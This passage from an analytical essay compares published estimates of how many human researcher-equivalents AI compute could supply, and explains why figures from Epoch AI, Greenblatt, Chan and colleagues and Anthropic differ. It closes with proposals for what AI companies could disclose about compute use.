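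Greenblatt's 360 differs from the middle of the table mostly because the estimates cover different things, rather than because of a disagreement of this kind. Epoch AI and Milkweed estimate the compute needed for tasks that current models can already do. Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough with the right software, whenever someone writes it. Greenblatt estimates the compute needed for a top expert's whole job when AI can first do all of it.

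Epoch AI and Greenblatt could therefore both be right about the same system. Suppose it does nine-tenths of a researcher's work at today's trivial cost. For the average to reach $3,000 an hour, the remaining tenth would have to cost $30,000 per hour of expert work, a hundred times an expert's pay. AI work can be that expensive. Epoch AI spent $44,000 for each Erdős problem that its runs solved. But nobody knows whether a tenth of AI research is like that, and Greenblatt assumed his cost ratio as an illustration. The figure in his row of the table deserves less trust than those in the neighbouring rows, even though it bears on the more important question.

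Differences in working hours make little difference here. Chan and colleagues and Epoch AI both leave out weekends. Counting weekends would lower their figures from 0.024 to 0.017 and from 0.07 to 0.05.

### What to ask

Most of the mistakes in reading these figures come from leaving one of the following questions unanswered.

- Does the figure describe AI that exists, or AI that nobody has built? If the latter, what does the author assume about its running cost?
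- Which tasks did the author measure? Usually it is programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' tool calls through its public API. The reader who worked out SemiAnalysis's costs guessed that work needing taste or a lot of context would take far more tokens than routine analysis.
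- Who is the human? A top researcher, a median one and a "digital worker" are different units.
- Does the compute pay for finished work, or only for time spent running? Failed attempts and human checking belong in the cost.
- Does the token count include text that the agents read? SemiAnalysis's coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, an even higher ratio than in RE-Bench.
- How many chips, on what date, and who else needs them? The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide for January 2026, nearly four times the total behind Milkweed's count.
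- Has the author already counted nights and weekends?
- Is the result an amount of labour or an amount of progress?

### "At least millions of top human researchers"

Chan and colleagues make this claim about AI that doesn't exist yet, and they assume it will need about as much compute to run as today's systems. They compare it with a top researcher. The token count comes from RE-Bench runs, including those where the agents didn't match the experts. The chip count includes chips that serve OpenAI's customers. The calculation already accounts for the AI working at night, and its result measures the amount of labour rather than the research progress that labour would produce.

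The table starts from the published central estimate of 20 million. Each later row adds one change to those above it, except that the final two rows are alternatives to each other.

| Change | Researchers |
|---|---|
| As published | 20 million |
| OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025, which could generate 35 trillion tokens a day | 70 million |
| 2.7 million tokens per researcher-day | 13 million |
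| Agents' long inputs cut the fleet's output to a third | 4.3 million |
| Only a fifth of these chips are free for research | 860,000 |
| Expert quality takes 10 times the tokens | 86,000 |
| Expert quality takes 1,000 times the tokens | 860 |

The 35 trillion assumes that OpenAI still used 44% of its chips to run models and got as many tokens from each as before.

The claim is fair as worded. Chan and colleagues refer to all the developer's compute and to today's running costs, so only the changes that bring the figure down to 4.3 million apply. That figure is uncertain, because long inputs could cut output by a factor of 40 instead of three, which would leave about 300,000.

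If a newspaper dropped the condition and wrote that OpenAI could employ millions of top researchers, it would be making a different claim. The rest of the table applies to that claim. The two bottom rows are guesses. The last row is not an extreme case, because Greenblatt's figure of 360 chips per researcher would give about 490 researchers on the same fifth of the chips.

By Tadepalli's formula, AI would have to be able to do more than 99.9% of research tasks before a company with 2,000 research staff could accept even the 4.3 million figure without adjustment.

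### Running agents, work led and people replaced

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it runs about 30,000 agents at once on one platform, and it rates Claude as "leading" 26% of its AI research and development. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. These findings can all be true because a running agent, a share of the work and a human-equivalent are different things.

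The number of running agents measures activity, and it includes agents that are stuck or waiting. This kind of measure is useful to hardware buyers. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* describes a benchmark that reports how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. The benchmark measures the system's capacity but not how much work the agents complete.

The share of work that AI leads measures coverage, so it can't exceed 100% however much labour AI supplies. It also depends on what counts as the work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls such fractions relatively useless, because having AI changes what work a company does. If agents write a thousand extra tests that nobody would have paid a person to write, AI's share rises without anyone being replaced. Another discussion on the same blog quotes a guess that AI could write 90% of the code and still make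 engineers less than twice as productive, because so much of the extra code would have little value.

Human-equivalents measure how much human labour it would take to get the same result. Anthropic's two figures convert to very different numbers of people. At RE-Bench's pace, 30,000 agents running nonstop would write 45 billion tokens a day, or the equivalent of 90,000 researchers by Chan and colleagues' conversion. But if 2,000 people do the 74% of the work that Claude doesn't lead, and the work itself hasn't changed, Claude's 26% is equivalent to the work of about 700 people.

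The finding about progress is a weak check on the 90,000. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain the company had observed. The post's author takes this to mean researchers working about 40 times as fast, but is very skeptical and guesses that five times as fast would be enough. To double its progress, a company with 2,000 researchers would need the equivalent of at least 78,000 more people by the first estimate or 8,000 by the second, and probably more, since adding people helps less than speeding up the existing ones.

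Since 90,000 is above both numbers, the absence of a doubling suggests that a running agent is worth less, possibly far less, than the three researchers the conversion implies. But Anthropic's agents may not all do research, its research staff may not number 2,000, and a shortage of chips for experiments could hold progress back even if the agents are good. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, in which case adding agents mostly lengthens the review queue.

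### Should anyone count in workers?

One reader of Epoch AI's article, who sometimes has to produce headline numbers, concluded that worker-equivalents probably mislead more than they help if people only skim the headline, which the reader thinks everyone does. Epoch AI itself cautions that its 7 million workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people, but that caveat is easily lost when someone repeats the number.

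A single figure can mislead even a careful reader because AI's abilities are uneven. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than a person's thinking time would suggest, and far more to do METR's software tasks. The figure averages over these differences, so it depends on the mix of tasks, which authors often choose because the data are available.

One argument for keeping human-equivalents as a unit is convenience. The commenter who first objected to Greenblatt's use of them granted that they are easier to model and an acceptable simplification for many purposes. Modelling AI progress also requires some measure of labour, and the obvious replacements, such as tokens or running agents, measure it less directly.

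Some conclusions also hold even if the count is far off. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total. Its 90% interval for the number of digital workers OpenAI could supply runs from 400,000, which is 40 times that staff, to 300 million, which is far below the world's workforce. So anywhere in that interval, on the tasks AI can do, OpenAI could supply more labour than all those companies employ but not enough to staff the world economy. For a TED-AI at Greenblatt's price, the same fleet would supply only about 1,300 researchers, which is fewer people than the companies employ.

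Readers can also use the compute per worker to check whether enough chips exist for a scenario. The Decoder describes one from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000. At Epoch AI's 0.07 chips per worker, that takes about 7,000 H100-equivalents, a small share of a leading company's chips. At Greenblatt's 360 chips per worker, it takes 36 million, more than the world had at the end of 2025. The number of workers is therefore useful mainly when the compute per worker is given with it.

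### What companies could disclose

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. The most useful one here is how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, evaluation, internal agents, and models that serve customers. Publishing this breakdown would replace Epoch AI's estimate that 44% of OpenAI's chips run models, and any guess about how many of those chips are free for research.

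Companies should be able to produce this breakdown, since they already track compute closely to control costs and plan training runs. But they have good reason not to publish it, because a rival could learn how much hardware they own and how productively they use it. Many stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore suggests that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals.

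Compute's share of all research spending is a less sensitive measurement, and accountants could calculate it from existing records. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing paid staff, but it could equally mean bigger training runs or more expensive chips, so it is hard to interpret without a breakdown of the spending.

The 14 proposed measures don't include tokens per completed task, which would do most to settle the disagreement between the estimates of 500,000 and 2.7 million tokens. The closest are the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score and the share of AI-written work found to have defects. OpenAI already publishes success rates for the tasks its researchers delegate, so it would only have to add the number of tokens agents used on both successful and failed attempts. If an attempt at a six-hour task uses 3 million tokens and 35% of attempts succeed, each success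 takes an average of 8.6 million tokens. That is about 11 million tokens for an eight-hour day, or four times what Epoch AI's median implies.

Figures that companies report about themselves may be biased. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggests that independent organisations check the results or collect the data themselves. But outsiders can't easily do this without the companies' help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

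CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions in *When AI Builds AI* that new measurements may not settle experts' disagreements, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. In particular, better figures for today's agents would not show how much compute it would take to do the tasks those agents fail. Companies could narrow that gap by running the same hard research tasks at several compute budgets and publishing the success rate at each. If ten times the compute reliably turned failures into successes, readers could estimate how much compute the rest of a researcher's job would take. If the success rate stopped rising at some budget, they would know that current models can't do the whole job with any amount of compute.
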